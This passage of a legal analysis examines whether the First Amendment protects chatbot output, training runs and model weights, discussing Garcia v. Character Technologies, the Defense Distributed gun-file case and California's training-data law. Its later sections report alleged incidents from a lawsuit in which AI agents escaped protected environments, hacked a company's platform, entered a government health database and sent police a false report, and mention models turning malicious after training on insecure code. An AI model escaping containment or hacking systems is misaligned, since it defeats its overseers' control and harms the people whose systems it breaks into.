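Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a chatbot has no First Amendment rights of its own. Volokh and colleagues write that current programs have no self to express. In 2016, the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton suggested that existing law contained surprisingly few barriers to protecting a sufficiently advanced AI speaker. They reasoned that such a speaker could help people discover the truth and govern themselves.

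Salib points out that Belgians can do the same, yet those in Belgium have no rights under the US Constitution. Animals have none either. In a 1983 case about a talking cat whose owners exhibited it for money in Augusta, Georgia, a federal appeals court remarked that the cat was not a person and the Bill of Rights did not protect it. Salib adds that if a model had rights, a court would have to decide whether each copy had them too, and whether one copy could bring a case that another had already lost.

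*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise finds no precedent for giving First Amendment rights to individual non-humans, though it doesn't rule out courts doing so one day.

Law professors Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik argued that a model's output isn't speech at all, because the model only produces text that statistically resembles its training data and has no thoughts to convey. Salib answers that models can solve problems that were not in their data, that nobody knows enough about consciousness to be sure what they lack, and that a reader can learn from the text regardless. He suggests treating a model like a foreign professor who has interesting ideas but no constitutional rights, so anyone who wants to protect the output has to rely on the rights of its readers.

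### The listener

Volokh and colleagues consider listeners' rights the best ground for protection. They point out that courts have protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of the audience, and that Americans can benefit at least as much from what chatbots tell them. They imagine a state law forbidding chatbots to criticise the government or discuss abortion. Such a law would keep voters from hearing arguments that might persuade them, whether or not anyone had a right to make those arguments. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60 per cent of American adults, and 74 per cent of those under 30, said they used AI to find information.

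An obvious reply is that a listener's right to hear speech covers a model's output only if that output is speech, which someone still has to show. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* gives the example of a tree falling in a forest, which is not speech even if someone is there to hear it.

A falling tree isn't speech just because someone hears it. But the listener learns only that a tree has fallen, while someone who asks a model about *Ulysses* gets sentences about customs officers and obscenity law that she can check, quote or dispute. Daniel Lyons makes a similar point in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. He says that courts have required expression to communicate something, but have never required a human being to produce it at the moment of utterance. That is a fair reading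 of the cases, although until recently judges had little reason to consider requiring a human speaker.

Salib accepts that listeners have rights, but he thinks they are weak when the speaker has none. He relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, the case about the Belgian Marxist's visa. The law that kept Mandel out targeted advocates of communism, yet the Court required only that the government have a legitimate and genuine reason for excluding him. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court let California's prisons stop journalists from interviewing particular inmates face to face. Officials had argued that publicity turned some prisoners into celebrities who caused disciplinary trouble.

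Judges traditionally defer to the government on both immigration and prisons, so these cases may not reveal much about listeners' rights in other settings. Salib tries to answer this objection with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), also an immigration case, in which the Court blocked the deportation of a union leader who was already living in the United States. Salib infers that the union leader won because he had speech rights of his own. But in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952) the Court allowed the government to deport long-term residents for having belonged to the Communist Party, even though they had speech rights too. The government's power over immigration therefore seems to explain much of the outcome in Mandel's case.

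*Lamont*, the case about communist mail, is a bigger problem for Salib because it involved neither a border officer nor a prison. He treats it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. That was part of the Court's reasoning, but the Court also described the law as a limit on the addressee's First Amendment rights.

Barthold goes further and lists eight Supreme Court decisions that he thinks establish a strong right to receive information. He leaves out *Kleindienst*, which he calls a wash. Several of his cases don't isolate the listener's right, though, because the speaker had rights too. A Jehovah's Witness who handed out leaflets in Ohio, for example, was exercising her own freedom of speech.

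His most useful example is *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books, even if they didn't know what was in them. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because booksellers would stock only what they had read, and the public would lose access to lawful books. Similarly, a developer who had to pay for every dangerous answer, however unforeseeable, might train its chatbot to refuse anything that sounded risky. *Smith* would be a good argument against liability without fault, but it is a weaker one against a ban on releasing a model that has already failed a test, because by then the developer knows what the model can do.

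The result for *Ulysses* depends on which version of the listener's right applies. If the right is strong, a law against the answer would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail. If Salib is right, the government needs only a good reason that isn't a pretext. A state could say it wanted to keep sexual material away from children, and a judge following *Kleindienst* might accept that. Salib expects safety laws to stay away from politics and insists that lawmakers' discretion would have limits, but *Kleindienst* is a poor source for those limits because it upheld a law aimed at a political doctrine. This is the most worrying part of his argument, and his own test for tools of speech would protect the reader better.

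Even under the strong version, the government could restrict some instructions for making nerve agents, since human authors have no unlimited right to explain weapons either. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to build a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent crime. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. In a 2005 article on such speech, Volokh himself would have allowed restrictions on information that could lead to harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), he adds that existing exceptions, such as the one for defamation, still apply to AI.

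The two sides therefore disagree less about VX than about rat poison. Most of these exceptions depend on what the speaker knew or intended, a test that is hard to apply to a model. Salib wants weaker scrutiny so that regulators can keep their margin of safety. Under a strong listener's right, the government would have to justify that margin with evidence, such as how often testers who could get a recipe for tear gas from a model could also get one for VX.

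### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal judge in Florida considered these arguments in May 2025, in a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a boy's death. The company runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app within a couple of months, grew withdrawn and left his school's basketball team. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

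Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied it with computing services and later licensed its model. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, a stage at which the judge must assume the plaintiff's account of the facts is true. They argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because the chatbots' output was speech that users had a right to receive.

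In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway accepted half of the listener argument. She ruled that the company could assert its users' rights, just as a beer seller had been allowed to assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But she questioned whether there was any speech for the users to receive. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media. Conway thought they had not explained how the chatbots were similar, and wrote that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

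She said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output is speech, but she did not rule that it isn't, and she let most of the case go ahead. She found Barrett's opinion in *Moody* instructive. Of Barrett's two examples, she thought Character.AI's output looked more like that of an AI tool that judges what is hateful than that of an algorithm carrying out its owner's decision.

Barrett's question doesn't quite fit the argument Conway was considering. Barrett asked whether a platform had made an expressive choice, which matters if the platform claims to be a speaker. The defendants in *Garcia* relied instead on the rights of listeners, and the readers of the *Peking Review* didn't have to prove that anyone with First Amendment rights had written it. Still, Conway was entitled to ask why output counts as speech, and the defendants had offered mostly analogies.

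Against Conway's ruling, Lyons notes that courts protect flag burning and armbands when they convey a message, and thinks it would be strange to protect wordless conduct but not words that answer a question. Barthold says that she decided "in the teeth of law and logic". *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an earlier AEI article, also criticised the ruling, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory. FIRE also explains that a defendant who loses this kind of motion has no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The case later settled, so the question was never finally decided.

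Another part of Conway's ruling may matter more in practice. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway held that it was a product for the purposes of Garcia's complaints about the app's design, but not her complaints about the ideas expressed in it. The alleged design faults included the lack of an age check and characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes two competing legal pictures of AI, as a speaker and as a product. Conway used both in one case, much as the judges in the mushroom case had distinguished a book from a compass.

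Under her distinction, parents could not bring a product liability claim over a chatbot telling their son what happens in *Ulysses*, but they might be able to bring one over the app's failure to ask his age. The distinction is harder to apply to a recipe for a nerve agent. The recipe is information, but a lawyer could call the lack of a safeguard against it a design fault, and could make the same argument about almost any answer a client disliked.

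A more recent lawsuit in Florida raises that problem. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, September 2026). The next month the widow argued that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the court agrees that OpenAI owed no duty, it can dismiss the case without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers were speech.

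## Whether training a model and sharing its weights are speech, 2024 to 2026

Even a ruling that ChatGPT's answers are speech would not settle whether the government may stop OpenAI from training its next model. A publisher's right to print a novel does not include a right to cut down protected trees for the paper. Building a model also involves several different activities, so "AI development" is too broad to classify as a whole as speech or not. Scientists publish a method, engineers write code to implement it, other staff choose the data, and thousands of chips process the data for months. The company ends up with a file of weights, which it may keep or release.

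### Research papers and training code

A research paper is clearly speech, because explaining an idea to other people is speech on any theory. Mark and Scher want the government to be able to classify some AI research, but even they expect judges to treat a ban on publishing it as a classic prior restraint, which governments can rarely justify. They suggest that research at a company may get less protection than research at a university, but that seems doubtful. Courts give less protection to advertising, but a paper on training methods isn't advertising just because its author works for Google.

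Classifying information also doesn't guarantee that the government can stop its publication. The Pentagon Papers were classified when the *New York Times* obtained them, but the government still had to ask a court for an injunction, and it lost. Prosecuting people after a leak is risky because a public trial may reveal more than the leak did. Mark and Scher note that officials therefore deal with many leaks quietly, through administrative penalties. These penalties work on civil servants but not on someone like a graduate student who has never held a security clearance.

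Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated any destruction by AI. The Associated Press has since reported on AI agents that hacked companies and government websites, but finished models did that damage. To stop a paper, the government would have to show that publishing it would lead directly and immediately to such harm. A reader of a paper on cheaper training still needs chips, data and months of work to produce a model.

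The government can more easily restrict researchers who want something from it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had broken a promise to submit his writing for review. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. An AI laboratory that wanted defence contracts might accept similar terms, but a professor who wanted neither a contract nor a patent could ignore them.

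Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers training code, which engineers mostly write in Python, because specialists use it to explain things to each other. The same reason persuaded the judges in *Bernstein*. They compare the code to the plans of a skyscraper, which communicate ideas between architects, engineers and masons but don't give the lift shafts constitutional protection. On this view, a company could publish its training code but would still have to obey a rule about running it.

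### Choosing the data

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, makes the fullest case that language models are themselves speech. He starts with the training data, arguing that people choose what to include and how much weight to give it so that the model will represent the world in a certain way. He thinks the public wrongly imagines training as a robot that eats the internet. If a developer trained one model only on Fox News transcripts and another only on MSNBC's, the two models would give very different accounts of the same election.

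In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice among other people's posts as expressive, and Paradis sees no principled reason to treat a developer's choice of training texts differently. Copyright law similarly protects an anthology because the editor chose and arranged the poems, even if she owns none of them.

He is very likely right about rules that govern training data. If a state forbade developers to train on articles critical of its governor, a court would surely apply strict scrutiny. A more plausible law might forbid training on papers about how to make viruses spread more easily. It would face the same test because it would also restrict training based on what the papers say, but the state would have a far better reason for it.

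The comparison with an anthology works less well once training starts. An anthology's readers see the poems its editor picked, but a chatbot's users normally see none of the training texts, only sentences the model generates using weights that were adjusted to fit those texts.

### The training run

The training run has the weakest claim of any step to be speech. Chips exchange numbers that nobody reads. As the Third Circuit summarises *Corley*, the DVD case, the First Amendment never protects what a programmer communicates to a computer, as distinct from what they communicate to other people through code.

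A developer can answer that training is like filming the police, which several appeals courts protect because the film may become speech later, even though nobody is listening while the camera records. If that comparison is right, training is protected because of what the model later produces. But a film shows what its maker chose to record, whereas a trained model might write a sonnet for one person and break into a bank for another, so a judge could reasonably think the connection between training and any particular speech is too remote.

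### Are weights instructions or expression?

Rozenshtein wrote his article in April 2024, when the Commerce Department had just finished collecting comments on open models. A group led by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla had warned the department that limits on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion. Rozenshtein replied by printing the source code for a tiny model next to a sample of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not work out what the weights mean, and a real model has billions of them.

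He places speech and non-speech on a spectrum, with model weights well toward the functional end because people almost never use them to communicate with each other.

Rozenshtein then considers the objection that weights might be scientific data. Raw seismograph readings are unreadable too, and a ban on publishing them would worry most people. The objection has more force than he allows. A scholar could print a table showing how often each word in Shakespeare follows each other word, and the table would plainly be speech. It would also be a simple language model, since a computer could use it to pick a likely next word. Rozenshtein answers that even if the First Amendment protects data, people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe anything. His argument therefore depends on how people use the weights, and it would not apply to someone who published them for study.

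Paradis says that Rozenshtein has put weights in the wrong category. An AI system consists of inputs, outputs, algorithms and weights. Algorithms are instructions, and he would give them only the moderate protection of the O'Brien test, as appeals courts have done with instructions for making drugs or evading tax. Weights are the data the algorithms operate on, and in a language model those data encode an enormous body of speech. He concludes that they are "pure speech" and that any law on the size, design or distribution of language models must pass strict scrutiny. He does not extend this claim to models of protein folding or Go.

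Mark and Scher rank algorithms and weights in the opposite order from Paradis. They think the First Amendment probably covers algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which they compare to the object code that the *Bernstein* appeal judges declined to protect. The rankings differ because Mark and Scher consider whether people can read the material, while Paradis considers what went into it.

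Paradis has a reasonable answer to the objection that people can't read a model's weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the numbers in a digital photograph either, but they are speech because a machine can decode them. He also argues that a model encodes a point of view, as a photograph does. However, decoding a photograph reproduces the picture somebody took, while running a model produces a new text that nobody composed and that may contradict the last one. Paradis concedes this difference but says it doesn't matter under current doctrine. He may be right, but the difference raises again the unsettled question of whether a model's output is speech.

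The purpose of restricting model weights matters more than whether the weights are "data" or "instructions". The punched cards in a loom are both, and a censor could control them to suppress a slogan woven into cloth, while a safety inspector could control them to stop looms from catching fire.

Even if Paradis is right that weights are pure speech, courts would not necessarily apply strict scrutiny to limits on them. He points out that the Supreme Court protects music as well as lyrics. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court upheld a New York City rule that required bands at Central Park concerts to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The Court applied a version of intermediate scrutiny because the rule limited how loudly bands played, regardless of what they played. A limit on a model's size looks more like a limit on volume than a ban on a tune. Paradis would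 need to show that size limits target content, and he mostly assumes this.

### Release

Releasing a model involves other people's right to receive information. This gives a developer better arguments about release than about training, because a ban on release cuts off users who already want an existing model. Rozenshtein also mentions a rarer case, in which somebody posts weights to protest AI regulation. He agrees that the First Amendment would apply, as it did when David O'Brien burned his draft card, but he expects the government would win if it had an important reason unrelated to the protest.

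Mark and Scher think that *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* would help the government restrict open weights. In that case, the Supreme Court accepted that even peaceful help could free a terrorist group's resources for violence, and it did not require proof that an attack was imminent. They argue that an open model with dangerous abilities would similarly make scarce expertise easy to obtain. But the law in *Holder* covered only help that people gave in coordination with a listed group or under its direction, and someone who posts weights for the whole world is not coordinating with anybody. The Court also stressed that independent advocacy remained legal.

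### The gun files

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, decided the most important recent case on computer files as speech. The case concerned files for making guns with a 3D printer, not AI. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes the files. The best known is for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number for the police to trace.

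New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed in July 2018 to stop supplying files for 3D-printing guns to residents of the state. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers digital instructions "that may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part. The company still publishes its files online, but it screens visitors and refuses people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. It sued together with the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members want to receive the files.

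The plaintiffs argued that all computer code is speech. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a panel of three, rejected this and held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Other code may count as speech, but whoever claims that it does must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates something. She told courts to look at five things:

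1. The technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code.
2. How people use the code in context, including how a writer or user interacts with it.
3. Who is communicating through the code, and with whom or what.
4. The purpose of the code, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea, or both.
5. What the code communicates, if anything.

Krause declined to follow *Junger*, in which the Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score that only musicians can read. She reasoned that a score has no purely functional use, since playing music is always expressive, and that writing a score does not by itself carry out a task. She also borrowed Kerr's argument that robbing a bank teaches people how to rob one. Her warning that a blanket rule would endanger laws against ransomware is less convincing. If the First Amendment covered ransomware, the government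 would only have to justify the ban, which it could easily do.

The plaintiffs also relied on the sentence in *Sorrell* that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause called that sentence dictum, a remark that was not needed for the decision and does not bind later courts. As she read the case, the Supreme Court assumed that the pharmacy records were a mere commodity and struck down Vermont's law because it discriminated against a viewpoint. She also read *Bartnicki* narrowly. In her reading, delivering the tape of the union officials' call was like handing out a leaflet because the purpose was to let people know what the officials had said. An AI company will have difficulty persuading this court that training is speech because it creates information.

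The judges upheld the dismissal of the case because the complaint lacked detail, and they did not decide whether the gun files themselves are speech. The plaintiffs had listed many types of file, including plain text about federal gun laws, without saying which ones the New Jersey law would forbid. They described the files' technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but gave no facts about what the files communicated. The trial judge had offered them a chance to add such facts, but they declined, apparently because they wanted a ruling on all code or none.

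### The five factors and published weights

Suppose New Jersey made it a crime to post the weights of large language models, and a company in Philadelphia that wanted to publish a chat model sued in federal court.

The file's technical nature would count against the company, because almost nobody can learn anything by reading weights. Most people who download them run them in a program, some after adjusting them for their own tasks. A smaller group studies the numbers directly to find out which parts of a network respond to which ideas. The company should name some of these researchers in its complaint and explain why they need the weights, since Defense Distributed lost because it lacked such facts.

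When a company shares a model's weights, it is hard to say who is communicating with whom. The company sends numbers to a stranger's computer, which on *Corley*'s reasoning is no more speech than flicking a switch, but the computer then produces sentences for its owner to read. The purpose of the weights is also both functional and expressive. Krause's examples of functional code run a car or spread a virus, and the New Jersey law concerns files used to make guns, whereas a language model's function is to produce language. Mark and Scher acknowledge, as an argument against their own position, that function and expression may be harder to separate in a language model than in a skyscraper.

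The company could show what the weights communicate by describing the positions and manners it deliberately trained into the model. Claiming that the model can discuss anything would help less, because an opponent could reply that the company had nothing in particular to say.

With those facts in the complaint, the company would probably get past the stage at which Defense Distributed lost. A scientist who posted a small model so that readers could check her paper would have a stronger case than the company, while a business that published a model for controlling factory robots would have a weaker one. Because the five factors give no single answer for weights, the debate between Rozenshtein and Paradis over which general rule to adopt may not help courts that follow Krause.

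### The petition to the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on August 10 as No. 26-184, presents two questions. One concerns an unusual dispute over where the case should be heard, because the Fifth Circuit had ruled that it belonged in Texas and the New Jersey court refused to send it back. The other is whether the First Amendment covers all "communicative computer code", or only code that shows further signs of being expressive.

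The company's lawyers argue that Krause considered function too early. Threats and calls to riot also have practical effects, they write, but courts treat them as speech and then ask whether the government may punish them. The comparison is incomplete because a threat works only through a person's understanding, which a printer doesn't need to follow instructions. The lawyers' procedural objection is stronger, since a plaintiff with an unfamiliar technology may now need an expert's account of it in the first filing, before any evidence is available. They add that the new test is spreading, citing *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, in which a federal trial court in Florida adopted the five factors within two weeks and denied temporary relief because the pleadings lacked the facts to apply them.

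The word "communicative" in the question already makes code sound like speech, which assumes part of what Krause's five factors are meant to determine.

The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey waived its right to respond. The Court requested a response anyway on September 24, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. New Jersey filed its brief in opposition on November 25, and the docket lists no decision on whether to hear the case. The Court turns down most petitions, including many for which it has requested a response. It could also take up only the dispute over where the case should be heard, without ruling on the code. The justices may also be reluctant to take the case because the complaint is thin and nobody has properly described the files they would have to rule on.

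### A licence for large training runs

Suppose Congress requires a licence from the Commerce Department before anyone starts a training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold in Biden's reporting rule and in SB 1047. The department must decide within 60 days and must grant the licence if the applicant can protect the weights from theft, keep the model inside its test environment, and shut it down. A company that wants to train a larger chatbot sues.

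The law is government action, so the First Amendment can apply. Congress has the power to pass it because these companies buy chips and sell services across state lines. Mark and Scher think an agency would need a new statute to create such a scheme, since courts now expect Congress to clearly authorise major rules.

The next issue is whether the First Amendment covers a training run. The government would argue that the law regulates what chips do, and that all five factors weigh against coverage because a training run is a private exchange between machines that communicates nothing to anyone. The company would argue that the run is a necessary step in making something people use to speak and read, and that the company's choice of data is editorial. A court could agree with either side, but the government has the better argument because the law doesn't restrict the choice of data. If the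 court agrees with the government, the law needs only a rational basis, and the company loses at this stage.

If the court thinks the First Amendment covers the training run, it must decide whether the law is content-based. The law's threshold is a number of computing operations, so it applies equally to a chatbot, a weather model and a protein-folding model, and the licence conditions concern locks and off switches. Paradis would still demand strict scrutiny, but a judge who followed *Ward* would call the law content-neutral.

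The licence would then be a milder, administrative kind of prior restraint. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, a content-neutral permit scheme does not need the *Freedman* safeguards, but it does need clear standards that a court can enforce. This law has such standards, but it would fail the requirement if Congress let the department refuse any training run that was "not in the public interest". In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave a mayor similar discretion over permits for newspaper boxes, because a mayor could use it to reward friendly newspapers.

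The court would finally apply intermediate scrutiny. Preventing cyberattacks is an important interest, and by late 2026 the government no longer has to rely on forecasts to show the risk. The alleged break-in at another company in July 2026 would be especially useful evidence, because the agents are said to have escaped from a protected environment inside OpenAI. If they did, a rule that applied only on release would have taken effect too late to prevent the break-in.

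The company's best argument is against the 10²⁶ threshold. If escape is the danger, Congress could require secure test environments for every capable model and let companies train whatever they liked inside them. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because smaller models may be just as dangerous. The government would reply that it can't wait to find out how capable a model is, and that size is the only thing anyone can measure before training. The law would probably survive if the government had decent evidence that larger runs produce more dangerous models. Otherwise the threshold would look like a guess, and the company might win.

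### A licence that depends on what the model might say

Suppose Congress adds a sentence telling the department to refuse a licence for any model likely to give people dangerous or misleading information.

The government can no longer defeat a First Amendment challenge at the first step by arguing that a training run is not speech. If officials base their decision about a run on what they predict the model will output, the First Amendment applies even if the computation itself expresses nothing. Similarly, a town may require a permit to build a garage, which is not speech either, but it may not refuse the permit because the owner plans to print pamphlets there.

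The law is now content-based, so it faces strict scrutiny instead of intermediate scrutiny. It would also need the *Freedman* safeguards: the department would have to prove its case promptly, and a judge would make the final decision. A film censor could watch the film, but the department would have to prove what a model will output before anyone has trained it, which is close to impossible. The word "misleading" would invalidate the law in any case, because it would let officials refuse a model whose political output they disliked.

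Congress could try again with a narrower test, refusing a licence only if the model would give a non-expert usable instructions for a biological weapon. The government's interest in preventing this is compelling, and the Supreme Court said in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) that a narrowly tailored law need not be perfectly tailored. Mark and Scher suggest that regulators borrow their definitions of serious risk from the companies' own safety policies, which the companies would find it awkward to call unreasonable. But it would still be hard to predict before training whether a model would fail the test, so the sensible solution is to let the company train the model, test it, and then decide about release. Strict scrutiny would therefore push Congress towards a narrower rule that applies after training, whereas a licence that depended only on size could apply before it.

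Many real proposals fall between these two statutes. A regulator testing whether a model can break into computers, for example, would have to read what the model writes. Mark and Scher say that such tests aim at conduct, but they admit that a court may call them content-based. They also acknowledge that training meant to change one behavior can change others, which complicates their case. Researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models sometimes became malicious in unrelated conversations. Safety training can also shift a model's political leaning. A company might therefore argue that complying with a hacking test had changed what its chatbot says about taxes. But intermediate scrutiny allows such side effects if the government has a good enough reason and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

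### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofit groups sued in San Francisco, asking a judge for restrictions that Congress has not imposed. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. It also alleges that agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

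The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

1. Letting AI systems improve themselves recursively.
2. Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.
3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
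4. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. The Associated Press reports that the plaintiffs want an order against developing or deploying new models. By mid-November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

The suit could fail before the court considers free speech. The groups say they have had to divert money and staff from other work, and a judge might find that this injury is not enough, or that unfair competition law was not meant to reach this far. If the case survives, the companies will almost certainly call the proposed injunction a prior restraint.

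In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court described injunctions against speech as classic examples of prior restraint. But a judge who orders a newspaper to stop dumping ink in a river has not restrained its speech, even if the presses stop for a week. Similarly, an order to stop training a model would not be a prior restraint if training is not speech, and it probably is not.

If the run does count, *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994) is probably the closest precedent. A Florida judge had ordered anti-abortion protesters, who had been blocking a clinic, to stay 36 feet from its entrance. The Supreme Court said this was not the usual kind of prior restraint, because the judge had acted on the protesters' unlawful conduct and not their message, and they could still protest elsewhere. But it applied a stricter test than it uses for statutes, under which an injunction may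 burden no more speech than necessary. The Court upheld the buffer zone at the entrance but struck down several other parts of the order, including a ban on images that patients could see from inside.

An order that dealt with hacking and escape would fit *Madsen* reasonably well, because the alleged wrong has nothing to do with opinions. A judge could forbid the companies from running agents outside a secure environment until they had fixed the fault. An order against developing "superintelligence" would be much harder to defend. Nobody agrees on where superintelligence begins, so a cautious company would stop much harmless work. If the order also covered the exchange of research, it would forbid speech whether or not training a model counts as speech. The ban on deployment would raise a different problem, because it would keep new models from millions of people who want to read what they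 produce.

In its own case against OpenAI, Florida asked a judge in September for a narrower order, which would bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and will resume once it has added safeguards. The motion is still pending. Unlike a freeze, such an order would let OpenAI continue if the overseer agreed, but it would also make the overseer a licenser. Unless the judge limited the overseer's role to matters such as security and containment, OpenAI could compare its position to that of Jay Near, who could publish again only if a judge approved of his newspaper.

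## Court rulings on AI disclosure and image laws, 2024 to 2026

The AI laws that American courts have considered so far are much narrower than a requirement to get a licence before training a model. One requires developers to describe their training data, and most of the others concern fake images and videos. None stops a company from building a model, but companies have challenged them with the same free speech arguments they would use against a limit on development, and judges have begun to rule on those arguments.

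### California's training-data law

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers that offer generative AI models in the state to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must cover the data's general sources, its approximate size, and how it serves the model's purpose. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information, or synthetic (software-generated) data. PPC Land notes that the law applies to models released since 2022 and exempts those used only for cybersecurity, aircraft operation or national defence.

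xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, it relied on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments as well as the First. The free speech claim was that California was telling the company what to say. Governments do this all the time to businesses, for instance by making food companies list ingredients, so courts have developed three tests for compelled speech:

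1. Strict scrutiny is the starting point when government dictates the content of a message. A law making bakeries publish their opinion of sugar subsidies would almost certainly fail it.
2. The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. It comes from a 1980 case in which New York had banned electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity. The government needs a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.
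3. The *Zauderer* test is the easiest for the government. In that 1985 case, Ohio wanted a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome. An ingredients list would pass.

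Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* and few survive strict scrutiny, so the choice of test often decides the case. That choice has become harder to predict since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required pregnancy centres run by opponents of abortion to tell clients about state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, partly because abortion is controversial.

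The Ninth Circuit has since extended this reasoning beyond abortion. It upheld a city's notice about mobile phone radiation in 2019, but later panels rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 it applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation.

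### Why the judge chose the middle test

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. He began with strict scrutiny, as Ninth Circuit precedent required, and asked whether the summaries were commercial speech. He thought they probably were, because they would help people compare models before choosing one.

xAI argued that the law was really an attempt to root out bias in training data, which would have made it politically controversial. Its evidence was a legislative analysis that mentioned bias. Bernal pointed out that the remark came from a supporter's testimony and that the statute itself required no disclosure about bias. xAI also said that the exemptions made the law content-based. LawAI, a legal think tank, considered that argument weak, since an exemption for defence systems doesn't favour any viewpoint.

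Bernal then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*. He suggested that he might find the required information factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising, and AB 2013 had even less to do with that than other disclosure laws did.

This was a cautious choice, and Ninth Circuit precedent didn't clearly require it. The phone notice that the appeals court upheld under *Zauderer* didn't correct a misleading advertisement either. *Central Hudson* concerned a ban on advertising, and a company usually loses less when it has to add a fact than when it is barred from speaking. xAI's best answer is that a list of data sources, unlike the notice about court costs in *Zauderer*, may be worth a great deal to competitors.

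Bernal said it was too early to tell whether California had asked for more than it needed, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The company had so far offered too little evidence, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about its "generalizations and hypotheticals". A developer that could show exactly which secret a summary would reveal, and to whom, would have a better case.

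xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as reported in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The court scheduled argument for November 18, 2026.

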